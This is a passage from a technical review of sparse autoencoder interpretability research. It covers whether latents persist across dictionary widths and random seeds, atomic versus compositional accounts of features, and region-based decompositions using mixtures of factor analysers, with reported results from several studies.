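Of the directions learned at width 4,096, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five wider SAEs. When the researchers instead matched latents by the correlation of their firing strengths, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted whether it would persist, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92.

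Persistence was lower at width 32,768, with 48.5% for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron. The random seed also affects persistence. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAE at the same width from another seed, only 54.5% of its directions recurred.

Wider SAEs also had about as many common latents as narrow ones, but more rare ones. In clustering, by contrast, adding clusters makes all of them smaller. This difference is partly due to how the methods work, since an SAE can activate many latents on one text, while a clustering method assigns each text to a single cluster.

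To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across any two collections. Their baseline was principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the data's variance each captures. At most 15% of those matched, and the median was 1%.

The range of 26% to 59% includes comparisons between collections that share texts. One of the five collections contains all the others, and only two pairs have no datasets in common, one of which separates datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they are known to change with the data. Retraining on the same texts with another seed better indicates how high the match rates could go. For Gemini, 87.0% of directions matched after such retraining at width 4,096, and 54.5% at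 width 32,768. Changing the texts therefore seems to remove some matches, but far from all.

For the third prediction, the researchers looked for known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it and measured that latent's F1 on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

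Some parents disappeared at intermediate widths and then returned. The table follows the latent that best detects words starting with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. The third column gives the size of its component along the corresponding direction in the widest SAE, and the last three give its recall on words with particular beginnings.

| Width | L0 | Component along "a" | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
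|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.91 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.92 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by comparing mixed latents to molecules, which combine several atoms. A very narrow SAE has a single latent for the whole family, and this latent points mostly towards the parent. A wider SAE has latents that each combine the parent with one child. At width 2,048, for example, the latent for "ab" consists of 0.85 of the "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction. The latent for "a" then does not activate on most "ab" words, as in absorption. When width and L0 are both large enough, the parent and each child get their own latent.

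The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the narrower SAEs an L0 of 128 as well. They tested this at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 but not at 2,048. The result suggests that the parent disappeared more because of the low L0 than because of the medium width, so its return in the original series may be due as much to the rise in L0 as to the extra width.

The widest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. But a feature could qualify as a parent while firing on just over 70% of its child's texts, so these pairs may still have gaps like those absorption produces.

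### How well the assumptions fit

The recovery principle assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input and that the SAE uses the same $K$. A one-word text and a long passage presumably need different numbers of features, and nobody knows $K$ for a real model. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, with 8 atoms active per input, small errors in L0 had little effect, but a much lower L0 sharply reduced the share of firing patterns that persisted. Their main experiment also departs from the theorem by using different L0 values at different widths. When they raised the L0 of the 4,096-latent SAEs to 128 and left the wider SAEs unchanged, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

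A cosine threshold of 0.7 is too low to distinguish an atom from a mixture. A latent that combines two perpendicular atoms equally has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for either. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. The latent for "a" at width 2,048 has a component of 0.92 along its counterpart in the widest SAE, yet it misses about three quarters of the words that start with "ab". Matching by firing strength is better evidence that a feature has persisted, so the shares of about 60% and 66% are more informative than the 70% for directions.

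It is also unclear how far results from embedding models apply to the inner layers of a language model. An embedding summarizes a whole text, which can discuss almost any combination of topics. A language model's activation belongs to one token, where many features exclude one another or always occur together. Peng and colleagues suggest testing inner layers next.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, offer a related theory and test it on the inner layers of several language and image models. They prove that descriptions with at most $K$ active atoms remain distinguishable if the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two atoms satisfies

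$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

This limit is 1/3 for two active atoms but only about 0.01 for fifty. Hu and colleagues score a dictionary by how nearly it meets the condition, with 1 meaning that it always does. The Gemma Scope SAEs they tested scored between 0.67 and 0.90. An SAE whose latents have learned thresholds and can be positive or negative scored above 0.98 in all eight combinations of model and data. The score describes only one dictionary, so it does not show that a dictionary of another width would contain the same atoms.

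Hu and colleagues also note that cosine similarities depend partly on convention. Stretching and rotating a layer's activations, then making the next layer undo the change, alters the angles between directions without affecting the network's output. They therefore measure overlap with a formula adapted to each dictionary. The same freedom applies to the postulate of Peng and colleagues, because transforming the activations also transforms the atoms, so a set of atoms can be unique only for a given set of axes.

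Even clearly separated atoms may not be the concepts people would choose. Hu and colleagues compared their atoms with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe words by basic units of meaning. About 1% of these units matched a single atom, while most needed a combination of more than six atoms from different layers. A canonical set could therefore exist but be too fine-grained to provide explanations unless its atoms are combined.

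### Where the two accounts conflict

Stitching tests whether a wide dictionary contains anything that a narrow one lacks, while persistence tests whether it keeps what the narrow one had. If a dictionary recovers more and more atoms as it grows, both will be true. The 657 novel latents in GPT-2 are therefore compatible with the atomic theory, as is Leask and colleagues' conclusion that their narrow dictionaries were incomplete.

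The disagreement is about what happens as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues think that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set, because the pressure for sparsity favours combinations such as "blue square". Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to separate into atoms, provided L0 is high enough. In Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco point in similar directions. Peng and colleagues think these latents share an atom for the region, which the dictionary could represent separately if L0 were higher.

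The practical advice differs too. Leask and colleagues advise fitting the width to the task. This is consistent with their tests on GPT-2, in which the accuracy of the best single latent rose and fell irregularly with width, depending on the dataset. Peng and colleagues recommend larger SAEs with a suitable L0. Their F1 scores support this, but they are for different models and categories, and L0 rose with width.

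The meta-SAE could be used to decide between them. If wide dictionaries inevitably combine features, a meta-SAE should still be able to decompose their latents however high the L0. If the combinations come from too low an L0, the latents should become harder to decompose as width and L0 rise together. One comparison by Peng and colleagues points towards the atomic theory. Among 22 latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity between decoder directions fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. L0 also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the comparison does not separate the effect of width from that of L0.

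## Describing activations by region instead of by global direction

Every method so far assumes that a direction means the same thing wherever it occurs. Even the subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi, which gives a feature several directions, can use those directions on any token. Another approach divides activation space into regions and gives each region a few directions of its own. Every direction is then specific to one region, so a general feature may have to be pieced together from the directions of several regions.

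### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation as the result of a random process. The process picks one of $K$ regions, with probability $\pi_k$ for region $k$, and starts at that region's centroid $\mu_k$, the centre of its activations. It then moves along the region's own directions, which are the columns of a matrix $W_k$, by random amounts $z$, and adds a little noise $\epsilon$:

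$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

The activations of one region therefore form a Gaussian cloud around the centroid, stretched along the region's directions. If $\Psi$ holds the variance of the noise in each dimension, the covariance of the cloud is $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$. The density of activations in the whole space is the weighted sum of the clouds:

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

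Training adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and probabilities to maximize this density at the training activations. It needs no labels and has no sparsity penalty.

To decompose a new activation, the researcher first computes each region's responsibility, the probability that the activation came from that region:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

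If one region has nearly all the responsibility, the reconstruction is $\mu_k + W_k\hat{z}$, where $\hat{z}$ is the best estimate of the amounts. The centroid $\mu_k$ gives the activation's general location, and the offset $W_k\hat{z}$ refines it. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves the density unchanged, so only the subspace they span is well defined.

### One activation decomposed both ways

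The two-latent dictionary in the earlier worked example represents "Canada" as $3 \times (1, 0) + 4 \times (0, 1)$, a weighted sum of the "country" and "starts with C" directions.

Suppose an MFA has one region for countries and one for animals, and half the names in each start with C. The countries lie at (3, 0) or (3, 4), so their centroid is (3, 2). The animals lie at (0, 0) or (0, 4), so theirs is (0, 2). Within both regions, activations vary only along (0, 1). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, "Canada" is 15 standard deviations from the animal region in the first number, so the country region has practically all the responsibility. Leaving out a small correction for noise, the MFA describes "Canada" as

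$$(3, 2) + 2 \times (0, 1) = (3, 4)$$

and "France" as $(3, 2) - 2 \times (0, 1) = (3, 0)$. The centroid represents an average country, which half starts with C, and the offset corrects this for each name.

The dictionary has one latent for "starts with C", which fires on both "Canada" and "cat". The MFA has a separate direction for it in each region, and nothing in the model indicates that these directions mean the same thing. With more regions, "Canada" could also have its own region, whose centroid, (3, 4), would combine both features, as the "Canada" latent did in the case of absorption.

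In a real model, an SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up many latents, while the MFA adds an offset to a centroid. Shafran and colleagues found a region in Llama-3.1-8B that covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards its centroid promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding one of the region's directions promotes "fantasy" and "RPG", and adding another promotes "detective" and "spy".

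### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions cover a theme, such as emotions, and others cover a single word in varying contexts. One region covers the token "National", and its directions separate contexts such as "League" and "Hockey" from "Commission" and "Congress".

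In Gemma, using more regions produced mostly narrower ones, while in Llama most regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000. A narrow region may represent little more than a word. According to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), in early and middle layers nearly all of an activation's nearest neighbours belong to the same word. In the last layers, the share falls to 20–40% for texts with a varied vocabulary.

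### Interpretability and localisation

Shafran and colleagues measured how much of a decomposition people can understand by dividing the total length of its interpretable parts by the total length of all its parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for public SAEs.

The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its published description was relevant to the text at hand. An MFA offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the farthest activations lacked. Weighting by length also favours a decomposition with one long part. If a centroid had length 9 and its offset length 1, an interpretable centroid alone would give a score of 0.9.

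Localisation is a stricter test because it checks the model's behaviour. The researcher changes only the part of the activation that supposedly carries a property, then sees whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In the RAVEL test, the property is the continent, country or language associated with a named entity. In MCQA, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

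The table gives accuracy in percent. For principal components (PCA), SAEs and MFAs, desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses labels to select the relevant entries. The DBM column shows the same procedure without a learned dictionary. DAS, the strongest supervised method, uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

| Model and test | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
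| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in all eight rows. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for this test, with only 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training examples, an advantage the SAEs presumably lacked.

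It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. On RAVEL, a single factor analyser, which has one set of directions for the whole space, did as well as the MFA. On MCQA, the single analyser reached only about 35% on both models, so the regions helped there. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% and 74.3%, presumably because it offers many more directions.

The MFA's centroids and offsets carried different information. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centroids on Gemma, the RAVEL scores hardly changed, but accuracy on MCQA fell from 80% to 39%. The region is enough to identify a continent in RAVEL, while finding the answer's position in MCQA requires the offset.

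### Steering towards a place

A centroid is a location, so Shafran and colleagues steer by moving the activation part of the way there:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu_k$$

Simply adding the centroid, as one would add an SAE direction, halved the average score from 0.24 to 0.12 in a trial on Gemma.

Each model continued the words "I think that" while being steered with 250 randomly chosen centroids or latents per layer. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept, and the score combined the best ratings over a range of steering strengths. The median score for MFAs was about twice that for SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in the early Llama layer. MFAs scored higher because their continuations expressed the concept more clearly, though they were less fluent (0.85 against 1.00 in the later Gemma layer, with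 8,000 regions). Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than MFAs or SAEs, as did a supervised steering method.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison, is less favourable. It tested steering with six concepts that have many members, such as animals and countries. Its score, from 0 to 2, also rewards following the prompt and mentioning a variety of members.

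| Model | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 |

The MFA did better on two models and worse on two. Appapogu and colleagues used only the best region for each concept, which may put the MFA at a disadvantage when a concept covers several regions.

They also found that much of the benefit of regional methods comes from starting at a concept's average activation. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around that average scored 1.39, almost the same as the MFA. On the other three models, such points scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the choice of directions mattered there too.

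### Images and text in shared regions

Vision-language models place image patches and text tokens in the same activation space. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) trained MFAs with 8,192 regions on two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their method, LENS, treats a region as mixed if images and text each make up less than 80% of its activations.

Mixed regions respond to both images and text. LLaVA had none at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. Qwen's high count at layer 9 is consistent with its design, which feeds visual information into several early layers. One mixed region in Qwen responds both to pictures of polar bears and to the words "polar bear". A single measure of the distance between images and text would not reveal these local overlaps.

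Kachko and colleagues then tested whether the regions help match images with words. For each of 1,000 object classes, they took a photograph and a picture of the written class name, and looked for the closest match by cosine similarity. In a late layer of Qwen, the closest match was correct 14.9% of the time using raw activations and 48.6% of the time using responsibilities and offsets together. In several middle-layer comparisons, accuracy was under 1% with raw activations, little better than chance, but stayed above 27% with the MFA's coordinates.

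Images and words can therefore correspond within regions even when the overall directions of their activations hardly agree. But raw cosine similarity also depends on what all activations share. We can't tell how much of the gain requires regions without a comparison that first subtracts the overall average. The gain also depends on the model, as LLaVA stayed below 5% on this task.

MFA steering had its largest reported advantage at layer 8 of LLaVA, where moving image activations towards regions dominated by images scored 1.31 out of 2. A vision-language SAE scored 0.23, and difference-in-means, which uses the average difference between examples with and without a concept, scored 0.09. Those examples were sentences, which may explain why difference-in-means worked so badly on images. People who rated 80 outputs also preferred the MFA, giving it a median of 1.64, compared with 0.31 for the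 SAE and 1.43 for prompting. In late layers, MFA steering was unreliable, and difference-in-means often did better when the target was a text region.

### What regions cost

The number of regions is as hard to choose as the width of a dictionary. When Kachko and colleagues increased the number of regions at LLaVA's middle layer from 1,024 to 16,384, steering text towards text regions improved from 0.65 to 0.92, but steering text towards image regions worsened from 0.74 to 0.56. The best number therefore depends on the use. The number of directions per region must also be chosen, and both teams gave every region the same number of directions.

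When a concept spans several regions, those regions need to be linked. Shafran and colleagues looked for links by comparing each region with the three whose centroids were nearest. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour shared the region's theme, and in 20% all three did. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger theme of emotions. This method can recover a broad topic, but it would not reliably link regions that share a property such as "starts with C", because those regions may be far apart.

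An MFA also assumes that each activation comes from one region, although a token can have several unrelated features at once. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by adding points from several curved shapes, then measured how much of each shape's variance a method recovered. The MFA recovered 38%, an ordinary SAE about 53%, and their own method, which adds up several small subspaces, 93% to 97%. Their method's success is unsurprising because the data matched its assumptions. The MFA's failure is more informative, because responsibilities give the probability that each region is the right one and cannot represent two regions being present together. When Fel and colleagues added up the MFA's subspaces instead, recovery rose to about 88%, which shows that the MFA had captured much of the right structure but combined it wrongly.

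Unfamiliar text is another difficulty. Shafran and colleagues warn that an activation unlike any in the training data still goes to the nearest region, even if it fits badly there.

Comparing regions across models is harder than comparing latents. A researcher could correlate the two models' responsibilities on the same text, as Lan and colleagues do with firing strengths. But the models may divide the same concepts differently, as Gemma and Llama seem to, and the researcher would still have to compare the directions inside matching regions as whole subspaces. There is some reason for optimism, because Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found similar local structure in the token embeddings of different language models and moved steering directions from one model to another.

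Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Kachko and colleagues test whether a region found in one kind of text keeps its meaning in another, or match regions between models. Kachko and colleagues come closer, since they trained on captioned photographs and tested matching on a different collection of images. Appapogu and colleagues test a limited form of transfer by using some members of a concept to choose a region, then counting mentions of other members. For countries, the MFA produced 65 such mentions on Gemma-3-1B and the SAE produced 24, but on Gemma-3-27B the MFA produced 25 and the SAE 51.

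## Whether retraining finds the same latents

SAE training starts from random weights. If a different seed gives a different dictionary, a latent may reflect one training run more than it reflects the model.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether retraining finds the same latents by comparing TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

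Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. Largely the same latents therefore go unmatched from one comparison to the next.

The overlap between seeds was smaller in wider dictionaries and at higher values of $k$, and larger after longer training. It was also larger for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of the differences between seeds, since it is worst at low L0, where the overlap was largest.

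Very small dictionaries are much more reproducible than large ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across five seeds in a dictionary with 15 latents. In the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, 91.8% matched at width 512, well above the share at width 32,768. But the effect of width varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

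Many of the latents that fail to recur are still easy to interpret. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the latent paired to it in the second SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a high description score is weak evidence that a latent will recur. It is also not good evidence that the model has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, some latents still got high description scores, although the share of stable latents fell sharply.

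### Ninety-six dictionaries of one layer

Comparing two SAEs shows how many latents recur but not how reliably each latent recurs. To measure this reliability, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Under the earlier definitions, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs, and an unstable latent has a match in at most four.

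The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. If all latents had the same probability of 0.75, a typical one would reappear in about 71 SAEs and hardly any would reappear in 91 or more. Depending on the comparison, 45% to 52% of latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

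These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test is easier, since it compares only decoder directions and uses narrower dictionaries. Longer training doesn't remove the problem, as about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much stable and unstable latents matter by removing random sets of each separately. Stable latents fire more often (on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18%), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely reduced the variance that the SAE explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when the reduced reconstruction replaced the real activation.

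Stable latents therefore carry most of the signal that reconstruction and prediction depend on. But both measures are averages over all text, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 could be essential for those tokens and still hardly affect either measure.

The result also suggests a way to build a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average description score was higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on targeted probe perturbation (0.090 against 0.107). During the training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, so those directions must help somewhat with reconstruction.

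Unstable latents tend to respond to the spelling of words. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Typical unstable latents fire on words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", while stable ones fire on phrases such as "so as to" and "no longer". Given only the descriptions, the language model GPT-5 could distinguish unstable latents from stable ones with 88% accuracy.

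### Same plane, different axes

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. A plane illustrates the second possibility. Suppose one SAE has latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are the same axes turned by 53 degrees. Both can reconstruct the activation (1, 2) exactly:

$$1\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0, 1) = 2.2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 0.4\,(-0.8, 0.6)$$

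One-to-one matching pairs these latents at a cosine of 0.6, so neither counts as recurring, even though both pairs span the same plane.

Latents can't have negative activations, so two perpendicular latents can represent only a quarter of a plane. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can represent all of it, and so can the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent is then 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Two training runs could therefore find the same subspace without sharing any latents.

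This may also help explain why TopK SAEs are less stable. In the example, both pairs of axes use two active latents, so TopK training favours neither. The ordinary penalty does distinguish them, because the total strength is 3 with the first pair and 2.6 with the second. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise suggest that a penalty reduces the number of nearly equivalent solutions. Their comparison on GPT-2 fits this, although the penalty costs some accuracy:

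| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU offers the best compromise here. It matches the accuracy of TopK at $k = 80$ with about a third as many unstable latents, but it needs slightly more active latents.

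To test whether real unstable latents share a subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable and stable groups, which is roughly the number of dimensions each group's directions occupy. In samples of equal size, unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and stable ones about 80%. The main directions among one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as their own.

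However, 65% of 768 is about 500 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. A subspace that large contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of a random direction, so much overlap would occur by chance. In a more specific test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, so the unstable latents do tend to lie in the same part of the space.

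An artificial example shows that latents can be unstable just because their features share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered a similar subspace for them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

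### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to identify them from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They called a latent stable if it had a match under both other seeds and unstable if it had none, and left out the rest. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$.

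They then trained a classifier on six properties that a researcher can measure in one SAE. One is neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i \in \text{10 nearest}} \cos(d_j, d_i)$$

The classifier uses six properties of a latent: crowding, how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the error grows without it, and two properties of its encoder. At $k = 64$, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, the highest of any single property.

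Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room to rotate the latents, as in the plane above. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that attract many latents in every run, whereas isolated latents may arise by chance from a run's starting point.

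Crowding and stability both depend on cosine similarity between decoder directions, so the link could be an artefact. In a crowded region, a latent might find a match simply because so many directions are nearby. Several controls count against this:

- Shuffling the labels 1,000 times brought the classifier down to an AUC of 0.50.
- When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance (0.501).
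- Crowding predicted stability about equally well among rare and common latents.
- The firing of matched latents agreed most closely in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, with a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.
- Requiring this kind of agreement as well as similar directions hardly changed the AUC (0.872).
- With five seeds instead of three, crowding became a better predictor, rising from 0.812 to 0.857.

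The low stability at $k = 256$ also has no simple explanation. About 69% of the latents never fired, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

This finding seems to conflict with the subspace account, in which unstable latents are packed into fewer dimensions, but both could be true because crowding is measured over a latent's ten nearest neighbours and effective rank over the whole group. Stable latents could form tight clusters that point in many different directions, with unstable ones spread thinly over a smaller space. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

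The classifier also works on models it wasn't trained on. On Pythia-410M it reached 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a classifier trained on that model's own latents. On GPT-2 it reached 0.772, compared with 0.823, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling, it did worse than chance. A researcher could therefore label stable latents once and reuse the classifier, at least for TopK SAEs of small models.

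The shared order of the training text probably makes the SAEs easier to match. Lim and colleagues also didn't test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model. In Li's ablation tests on image models, the two latents had the same effect in 12% to 70% of all matched pairs, depending on the setting, and in none of the shuffled pairs.

Li's results also explain why similar directions aren't enough. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two latents' firing strengths across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The relative difference between what the two latents add to the activations is

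$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If the latents are equally strong and $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, the difference is $2 - 1.62 = 0.38$. Li's limit is 0.25, so this pair would fail even though both values are high. Applying the limit to this formula, without running the later layers, gave a different outcome from the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs.

### Whether consistency should be a requirement

Researchers might reasonably demand stability if it varies this much. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that every SAE evaluation should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. The 2025 version went further and called for making consistency an essential criterion.

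Song and colleagues mainly argue that interpretations should accumulate. If each run produces a different dictionary, researchers have to describe its latents again and can't easily replicate one another's findings. Consistency would also help when an SAE is trained on private data, since outsiders can't check the descriptions against the text. They add that methods such as steering already assume that a latent is a well-defined object.

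They measure consistency as the average cosine similarity of matched latents, ignoring sign. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, and $\pi$ ranging over all one-to-one pairings, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This average is not the share of latents that recur, because it can be high even when many pairs fall below the 0.7 threshold. The similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated the similarity of the latents' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for closely matched pairs and 1.7 for poorly matched ones.

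Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK to be the most consistent types of SAE, but two other groups, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found TopK less stable than SAEs with the ordinary penalty. One likely reason for the disagreement is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ordinary SAEs almost never fired, which lowered those SAEs' average consistency. The other studies may have had fewer such latents. An SAE's ranking therefore seems to depend on both its type and how well it was trained.

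They also prove that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary under ideal conditions, but those conditions are far from realistic. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, the theorem's set of examples would contain more than $10^{360}$ activations.

Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the instability that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, an unstable latent can still be worth having. An experiment by Song and colleagues supports this by showing that a latent can match a real feature well and still not recur. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The match with the true features was very close (0.95), but the match between runs was only 0.77, because each run filled its spare latents differently.

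Results on real models support the same conclusion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with references trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less text came close to the reference in reconstruction, detecting concepts with a single latent, and targeted probe perturbation. Two SAEs can therefore be about equally useful while sharing few latents.

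Differences between runs can be an advantage. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combined SAEs trained from different seeds by averaging their reconstructions, which amounts to joining their dictionaries. It also trained SAEs in sequence, each on the errors left by the previous ones. These combinations did better than a single larger SAE at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations. The gain may not come from the unshared latents, however, because averaging also cancels some of each SAE's errors.

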